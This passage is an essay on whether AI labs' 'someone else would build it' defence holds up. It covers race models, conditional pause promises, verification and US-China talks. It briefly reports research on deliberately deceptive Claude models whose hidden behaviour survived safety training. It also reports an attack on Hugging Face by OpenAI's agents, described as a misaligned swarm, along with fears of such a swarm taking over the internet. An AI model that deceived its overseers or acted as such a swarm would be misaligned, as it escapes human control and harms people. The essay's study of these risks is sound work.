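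The example also assumes that care can halve the risk, which depends on how hard alignment is. In 2023, Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. If alignment is easy, careless developers will probably manage it too, so it matters little who wins. If it is practically impossible, a careful developer will fail like everyone else, and Anthropic said its role would then be to sound the alarm so that the world could stop. Having a careful developer get there first helps most in the intermediate cases, where safety is achievable but takes a lot of work.

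### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might affect precautions. In the model, n teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

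A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number, µ, measures how much ability matters compared with corner-cutting. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that a high µ means a company probably has to sacrifice only a small part of its score to be safe.

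The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

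This holds while µ is smaller than en. When µ is larger, every team chooses full safety. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

Information increases the risk in this example. If each team knows its own capability, the risk rises to about 67% with two teams and 83% with five, and the figures are the same if every team knows everyone's capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

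The model can't settle whether founding another AI company makes AI safer, although its result seems to count against doing so. It assumes that all teams are equally hostile and equally willing to trade safety for speed, so it doesn't include a company that is more careful than the rest.

A third team that insists on full safety would win only about 4% of the time against the two teams that choose a safety level of one half, if those two didn't change their behaviour. Its precautions would slow it down too much. To reach the 30% in the earlier example, it would have to be considerably more able than its rivals, or safety would have to slow it down less than the model assumes. Anthropic hopes for the latter, since customers may prefer an AI model that behaves reliably.

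The political scientist David Karpf wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about. If he is right, either caution slows a company little, as Anthropic's leaders would say, or Anthropic has not been very cautious, as critics of its looser safety policy would say.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how quickly labs move from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains a commercial prize by getting there sooner, but bears only part of the extra danger it creates, because a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power they devote to research, the transition would take 69 months and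 the risk would fall to about 4%.

Those numbers are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition to make the labs race at the assumed speed. The direction of the results is more informative than their size. In the calculated cases, adding labs raises the total risk, even when each lab devotes less of its computing power to research.

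One result from Gan's model partly supports the companies. When a single lab holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for everyone. But the rivals do not fully replace the missing work, so holding back still reduces the risk somewhat, though how rivals respond depends on how the prize is divided.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that close competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more up front, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The researchers concluded that opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind can drive unsafe choices, and that appetite for risk alone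 does not explain them. But players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company also risks other people's lives.

### Was AI coming anyway?

Karpf rejects the idea that any particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, made a broader case in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She listed technologies that people have held back despite good reasons to pursue them, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos, gene drives (which spread a gene through a wild population), geoengineering and nuclear power. Her list also included vaccines against strep A, which by her account American regulators kept out of human trials for decades while the bacterium killed about half a million people a year.

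Editing human embryos is a good test of this argument because someone else did eventually do it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and there was no rush to copy him. Anyone who had predicted that somebody would do it anyway would have been right, but one man's experiment was very different from a whole industry editing embryos.

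The usual reply is that little money or military power was at stake in most of these cases. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts the 1975 Asilomar conference with the Boeing 737 Max. At Asilomar, rival scientists agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, which did much to keep the research from outpacing their understanding of its risks. Commercial rivals rarely hold back, and the article gives Boeing as an example. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the 737 Max's limitations, and people died as a result.

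Even a treaty may not be enough. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Nuclear power is Grace's strongest example, because many countries restricted it despite its great economic value. But China kept building reactors while Germany closed its last ones. Her examples show that societies can delay or limit a valuable technology, but they are weaker evidence that every country would give one up.

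If the companies' absence would only delay AI, that may still be enough to undermine their defence. If AI would have arrived five years later without them, then building it sooner has taken away five years the world could have used to prepare. The replaceability argument therefore works only if AI would arrive at about the same time without them.

History gives some support to that stronger claim. Much of today's progress relies on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Several future founders of Anthropic worked them out at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported a similar pattern two years earlier, so someone else would probably have found and used the laws before long.

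Anthropic's experience in 2022 also suggests that one company holding back does little to delay a race. It had finished training its first Claude model by that summer, and Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had made the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It is evidence of restraint, but OpenAI's launch is also the best evidence that a rival would release a model if Anthropic held back.

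But ChatGPT came from a company that Altman had founded because he thought AI was inevitable. In May 2015 few organisations were seriously trying to build general AI, and the most prominent was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. By 2022 Altman's prediction that AI could not be stopped looked far more certain, partly because of what he and his colleagues had done. Somebody who predicts a race and then enters it is partly responsible for it.

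The same applies between countries. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is serious because American protesters and regulators have little influence over what China builds. Those who favour racing see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because racing makes the other side more likely to race too. If China speeds up in response to the United States, an American company cannot say that China would have moved just as fast anyway.

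### Has a careful company made AI safer?

Anthropic's case for research on large models has held up fairly well. In 2023, Vox watched Evan Hubinger's team plan an experiment to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude and test whether ordinary safety training could remove the deception. The results, published in January 2024, showed that the training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, so tests on small models alone could have given false reassurance.

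Amodei made a stronger claim in September, when he wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because studying alignment in the models of that time was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety research. He is probably right that researchers can learn more from more capable models. But laws, inspection systems and agreements between governments also take time, and work on those did not have to wait for better models.

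It is also unclear whether safety researchers have to work for the company that trains the model. Anthropic argued in 2023 that they do, because ordinary customers cannot examine a model's inner workings or change its training. But in 2026 it began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. If that arrangement works well, outsiders could do much of the research on other companies' models, and a safety-minded company would have less need to build its own.

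The rest of the argument is that Anthropic can influence other companies. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and the market pushes others to adopt it. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This seems plausible in a field where a few hundred researchers can choose their employer, but he does not name a practice that spread this way, and outsiders cannot check how often it happens.

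The best public example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies at the Seoul summit promised governments they would publish such policies. It is hard to prove that the other companies copied Anthropic, because governments were asking for the same thing, but the order of events and the similarity of the documents make some influence likely.

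Bad ideas can spread in the same way. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. This applies the replaceability argument to a safety rule. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it too might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause. If every company makes its precautions depend on those of its rivals, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

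Independent grades suggest that Anthropic is more careful than most of its rivals, though its lead over some of them is small. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The institute has since condemned Anthropic, so it is hardly biased in the company's favour.

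These grades support the claim that it matters who gets there first if the alternative to Anthropic is xAI or Meta, but much less so if the alternative is OpenAI. They also show the limits of Anthropic's influence, because two of its largest American competitors were still far behind more than two years after it published its policy. Even the most careful company in the group was doing badly in the area that matters most for extinction risk.

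### Did OpenAI and Anthropic speed up the race?

OpenAI almost certainly did. Google's researchers had invented the type of network that GPT models use, and Google had built its own chatbots but had been slow to release them. TIME wrote that ChatGPT's launch set off "a frenzy of hype and investment". Google declared an internal emergency within weeks, released its own chatbot a few months later and merged its two main AI research groups. In February 2023, Satya Nadella, who runs OpenAI's biggest investor, Microsoft, said he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google.

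That result counts against Altman's original argument. He had wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and OpenAI's success gave Google a strong reason to hurry. His defenders can answer that ChatGPT also alerted the public and governments while models were still fairly weak. TIME noted that it made regulators aware of dangers Amodei had worried about for years. Without it, the protests outside AI companies might not exist either. Whether a few years of warning were worth a faster race depends on how well governments use them.

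Anthropic's founders helped speed up AI development before they started the company. The team that worked out the scaling laws also led the training of GPT-3, and Anthropic describes both as part of its history in its 2023 essay. Anthropic also acknowledges there a dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but it also helped turn raw language models into products people would pay for. Anthropic maintains that it was safety research, but safety research can also speed up the industry.

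At first Anthropic tried to limit this effect. It said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also said it had waited to release Claude until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which TIME described as, by some measures, the most capable model publicly available at the time.

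Some people felt misled. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic says that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic then changed course without clearly admitting it.

The 2023 essay says that Anthropic must make "every effort" to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research speeds up the deployment of dangerous technologies. It also warns against being so cautious that careful researchers only work on systems far behind the frontier. A reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to stay slightly behind its rivals, but the essay does not promise that. We know what Anthropic's leaders said in private only from testimony, and people can leave the same conversation with different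 ideas of what somebody promised. There is good reason to think that Anthropic encouraged an expectation it later disappointed, but less reason to say that it broke a definite commitment.

The replaceability argument depends less on the promise than on the effect of the releases. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Andy Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss how the company would affect other labs, or the enormous incentives its founders, funders and staff would have to speed up. Amodei's November essay partly addresses this. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and calls this a real tension, but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

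He does not estimate the size of either effect, and perhaps nobody can. But Anthropic is unlikely to have a strong influence on its rivals' safety and almost none on their speed. If OpenAI watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its safety policy, it will also hurry to beat Anthropic's new models. Rivals are probably quicker to match a better model than better precautions, because a better model wins customers at once, while customers may never notice better precautions.

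Amodei also concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic therefore has an option between leading and closing down, which the argument usually leaves out. It could train models slightly behind the best ones, study them, publish its safety work and campaign for laws. It would lose influence and a great deal of money, which is also why this would test the strategy better than another safety policy would. But according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has told investors that it will not slow the pace of development on its own.

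The argument seems stronger as a reason for Anthropic not to shut down now than as a reason to have founded OpenAI in 2015. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, many of its researchers would join competitors, other companies would use the chips it uses now, and xAI and OpenAI would have one fewer careful rival. In 2015, Altman was deciding whether to add a second large effort to a field with very few. He had more power then to affect the speed of the race, and less evidence that the race was inevitable.

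### When "it makes no difference" fails as an excuse

In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished two excuses that people often confuse. One is that someone else will do it if I don't, and the other is that my own contribution is too small to matter.

Glover tested the second with a story about 100 villagers who are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but they all go hungry as before. Each bandit has still taken 100 beans, and Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the whole.

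This matters for AI because even a small share of an enormous harm can be very large. If a company's work raised the chance of extinction by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would cause about eight million expected deaths in a world of just over eight billion people. The company could not excuse that by pointing out that the total risk had hardly changed.

The excuse that someone else would do it is harder to dismiss. Glover took consequences seriously, and if another person would do exactly the same thing, refusing may achieve nothing. But people who use the excuse tend to leave out that taking part makes it easier for others to do so, and that refusing may encourage others to refuse. The excuse also fails if a replacement might not be found, or would come later or be less able, because the person's participation then makes a difference. A highly skilled team of AI researchers is hard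 to replace at short notice, as their salary offers suggest.

Amodei says that Anthropic makes a difference for the better, which is a more ambitious defence than saying that someone else would build it anyway. That excuse requires showing only that the outcome would have been the same. Amodei has to show that Anthropic's good effects outweigh its bad ones, and the evidence does not yet establish that. Neither defence answers people who object to companies exposing them to a risk without their consent, because a company doesn't gain the right to impose a risk just because another company would have imposed it.

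The excuse also runs into difficulty when several companies use it about one another. If either Anthropic or OpenAI stopped alone, the other would carry on. Each can truthfully say this, although the two, together with Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, account for most of the race in the United States. The conditional pause that protesters have asked for is meant for this situation. If all five could stop together, the only "someone else" left would be a developer outside the group, most likely in China.

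## Would a promise to pause together settle the matter?

Stop the AI Race asks for a promise that allows for the companies' main defence. Even if Anthropic cannot stop while OpenAI carries on, it can promise to stop when OpenAI and the others do. In March 2026 the group wanted every chief executive to commit publicly to a pause "if every other lab does the same" (SFist, 2026). By July the condition was that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same" (Financial Express, 2026). Under the newer wording, a large Chinese company could still hold up the pause but a small start-up could not, and a lab would have to do more than announce that it had paused.

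The novelist Robin Sloan wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI in general. He came because this group had an objective that someone could conceivably meet.

A promise to pause together requires nothing of a company until its rivals stop. A leader who builds AI only because his competitors do therefore has little reason to refuse, unless he thinks nobody could ever check whether the others had stopped. If he refuses anyway, he probably has other reasons for building, and the public can ask what they are.

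### What the companies have answered

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to saying yes. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company was willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said. He said he had long dreamed that the world's best researchers would take the final steps towards human-level AI together, in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange along with a comment by the journalist Robert Wright, who thought this was pretty easy to say because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon.

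Stop the AI Race counts the answer as a success because it had wanted a conditional pause from DeepMind at its September 2025 protest. But the answer was only a reply to an interviewer's hypothetical question, and Google has not adopted it as policy. The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* says that Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August, in which case someone else would now have to make the promise.

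As of July, the companies had not replied directly to the group, according to Financial Express. Their leaders have since talked about slowing down without promising to stop. Sam Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, he and Elon Musk both endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, telling the New York Times that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

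Amodei gives the clearest answer, and it is closer to no. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone paused, including China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that covered all relevant parties, a question the blogger Scott Alexander had already raised. If Amodei would still oppose it, competition is not Anthropic's only reason for continuing.

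### Two games

Whether a promise could work depends on what each company stands to gain by racing while the others pause. In a simple example, two companies each choose to pause or to race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each result is for the company making the choice.

| The company's choice | If the other pauses | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
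| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the assurance game, pausing together is the best result for both companies, and a company races only because it fears pausing alone. If the chance that the other company pauses is p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is therefore better when p is above two thirds.

The two-thirds threshold is harder to reach with more companies. If one company that keeps racing can spoil the pause, a company with four rivals needs the chance that all four stop to exceed two thirds. If the rivals decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to stop. Public promises could help a great deal, because they would give each company a reason to think the others are more likely to stop.

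In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that races while the other pauses gets 5. If p is the probability that the other company pauses, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average and pausing is worth 4p. Racing is worth more for every possible p, so a company does better by racing even if it is certain that the other will pause. But if both race, each gets 2, when each could have had 4 if both had paused.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a *conditional* promise is more useful than an ordinary one. If each company will pause only when it can see that its rival has paused, neither can get the payoff of 5 by racing openly, only by cheating in secret. A company that refuses the deal gets 2, while one that keeps it gets 4.

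Good enough inspections can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats, and a company that is caught loses 4. The average penalty for cheating is then 2, which lowers the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 3 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Repetition would help too, since a company that gained 1 by cheating in one round would lose 2 in every later round once the other stopped cooperating. But that threat would not deter a company that could gain a decisive lead by cheating for a single round.

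The protesters mostly talk as if they were in an assurance game, or something even less competitive. One of their signs in July read "In a race off a cliff no one wins". Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a similar case in her 2023 TIME essay, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so even the side in front could lose by hurrying. She compared this to people crossing thin ice towards riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints because he thinks a neighbour might sprint can drown them all.

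Company leaders tend to describe what Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic wrote in June that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because a developer that kept working while others paused could take the lead (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, 2026).

Much of this disagreement is about how large the danger is. Suppose that pausing together is worth 4, and that winning the race alone is worth 6 if the AI turns out well and nothing if it ends in catastrophe. At a one in six risk of catastrophe, winning alone is worth 5 on average, which gives the prisoner's dilemma. At a one in two risk it is worth 3, which gives the assurance game. The game changes at a risk of one in three, where winning alone and pausing together are worth the same. Amodei's past estimates, 10% to 25%, are below that threshold and so give the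 prisoner's dilemma, though they cover other bad outcomes besides extinction. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is more likely than not should want to pause whenever the others will, even without a penalty for cheating.

### What "credibly" requires

The companies would first have to agree on what to stop. The demand refers to "frontier model development", but Financial Express reported that marchers in July wanted companies to restrict all new model training. Neither phrase makes clear whether a company could keep improving a finished model with extra training, or let thousands of copies of it search for better training methods. A pause that stopped only the largest training runs would still allow both.

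Someone then has to check that the promise is being kept. Inspectors would have something to look for, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander's satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a character who supports a pause claims that the United States and China could monitor each other's data centres less intrusively than countries have monitored nuclear weapons. Anthropic is more pessimistic, and warned in June that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their ingredients have many other uses. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a new model.

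In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), written for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with a rule on large-scale AI: security features built into the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Because the methods overlap, a cheat would have to defeat several at once. But they warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested some of the equipment, and that monitoring on this scale needs safeguards against abuse. Governments probably could not rely on such a system next month, but they could start building it.

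Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty for such a pause. It published its latest proposal in May 2026 and modelled it on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Enikos, a Greek news site. Under an earlier draft by the institute's researchers, from November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, far below what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit research that made dangerous AI possible with less computing power, because a limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve.

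That ban on research is the most necessary part of the design and the hardest to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but can't easily detect a better training method that may exist only in somebody's head. The nuclear model is also flawed because the 1968 treaty let five countries keep their bombs while asking others not to build any, and a country that is behind in AI may not want to sign a similar deal.

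Competition law is another obstacle, at least in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact among five companies to withhold better models looks a lot like such an agreement. Safety motives may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. Congress could remove the obstacle by granting an exemption or ordering the pause itself. Companies can legally lobby together for either measure, so competition law is a poor reason not to ask for one.

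Last, somebody has to decide when the pause ends. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests that America and China agree on "red lines" that would start a pause and "green lines", methods of control that researchers would have to demonstrate before development resumed. *What happens after we stop AI?* instead leaves the question until after the stop, because "the house is on fire". That may be good advice in an emergency, but it makes agreement harder. A company is more likely to stop if it knows what would let it start again, and without green lines the conditional pause could become the permanent ban that some signatories would never have accepted.

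### Requests for a brake from inside the industry

In July, employees of the frontier companies asked for less than a pause. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures a day after its release. He stresses that the letter prepares for future coordination and does not ask anybody to slow down now. That is partly why so many people could sign it. The Decoder reported that Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

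Critics objected immediately. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established companies of trying to keep new ones out. Sinofsky's objection applies more to the chief executives who supported the letter than to ordinary employees, who cannot stop a company by themselves. Catalini's question supports the letter's request, because someone must build the tools for checking compliance before China can credibly agree to wait.

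On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced, he wrote, that companies must slow the rate at which their models improve, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

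1. Each company gives independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with reliable ways to verify them.

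Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step alone and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". For the third step he listed several levels of ambition, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик"*: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, joint tests before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement and, hardest of all, a general slowdown or temporary halt. He thought this last option, which is what the protesters demand, was unlikely in the near future because it would be difficult to verify and a country might break it.

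*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote "Dario is right". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Axios, 2026). Since the heads of three rival companies and OpenAI's chief scientist agreed, p in the assurance game should have risen. But they agreed only on a slower pace, and none of them said how slow.

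Karpf asked instead who should set the pace. He welcomed Amodei's criticism of a race to the bottom but objected to an industry that regulates itself. The Tribune similarly objected to companies that profit from AI deciding alone how much risk societies accept. A conditional pause is open to the same objection if the companies alone write the conditions. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants government to require the first step and make the second possible.

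Outside evaluation is the only step that outsiders can already judge. By late November, six METR researchers had been working inside Anthropic, with access, since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026). But thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. Full access will be much harder to arrange between Washington and Beijing than between an American company and evaluators it chose itself.

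### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, and Altman replied that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports this exchange and the response from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony. That reaction should not have surprised Amodei, who wants Beijing to cooperate on safety and Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. From Beijing, his plan can easily look like an offer to freeze the race while America leads.

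Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must lead in AI and that they have a substantial advantage in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that PauseAI answers the China objection by asking for a treaty that China signs too. It is hard to tell how interested China is in such a treaty. A country that is behind gains when the leader stops, but it may suspect that the leader will stop only until it has made its lead permanent.

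Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December. After their September summit in Washington, the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. But Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His estimate weakens his own argument. If the lead is a year and China keeps its present speed, the United States could pause for six months and still be six months ahead. But China might use the time to catch up faster, for example by copying American models.

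By November the protesters were addressing their demands to the American and Chinese presidents. Enikos reported that about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI on 14 November to ask for a treaty between the two countries against developing superintelligence. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explained that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

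They did not get their treaty. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). When Trump met Xi that day, Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously.

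Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a move China opposed. The agreement on military decisions is worth having, but it concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit what companies train. The incident channel might matter more for a later pause, because telling each other about accidents would give the two governments some practice in exchanging the information an inspector would need.

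Anthropic has taken the most concrete steps since then. On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced successor (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Punto Informatico reported that Anthropic will impose such a wait on itself, but for only 14 days. The company also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security. The difference between 14 days and 60 or more roughly shows how much longer Anthropic says it would wait if its rivals had to do the same.

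Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they intend to moderate their work rather than stop it. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied to Amodei that laws are better than blog posts. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the chances of passing a law, but Trump can veto it.

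### A pause that worked

Scientists have paused research before. In July 1974, eleven biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms. They worried that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause cancer in animals. By Berg's later account, researchers everywhere respected the request. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, but kept some experiments off limits. The next year, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the field, issued formal guidelines.

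Most of what makes a promise to pause credible was in place. The letter named the experiments to avoid, the conference gave scientists a date for reconsidering, and the funder could later withhold grants from people who broke the rules. A scientist who cheated would also have gained little, because publishing the result would have revealed the cheating.

AI companies differ on nearly every point from the biologists who paused gene-splicing research in 1974. They can profit from a better model without publishing how they made it, and they answer to investors more than to a common funder. The pause set a biologist's work back by some months, whereas Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. The biologists also stopped when there was hardly any gene-splicing industry and no one had a competitive business to lose, since Genentech, the first big company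 in the field, was founded in 1976. Frontier AI companies already have such businesses.

Despite these differences, Asilomar is still a useful model for the scope of a pause. The biologists paused a short list of experiments and left the rest of biology alone. A pause limited to AI systems that develop their own successors would be closer to that model than a halt to all frontier training, and Amodei's proposed speed limit is already a step toward this narrower approach. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, an earlier version of Karpf's complaint.

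### Would it make things worse?

A pause might only delay progress and make it more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for training quadruples each year. If companies stop training for two years but keep buying chips, the first model after the pause could use 16 times as much computing power as the last one before it. Progress would then come in one sudden jump when it might have come in several smaller steps, each with a chance to notice problems. A pause that collapsed early could be even worse, because the first company to break it would find its rivals unprepared.

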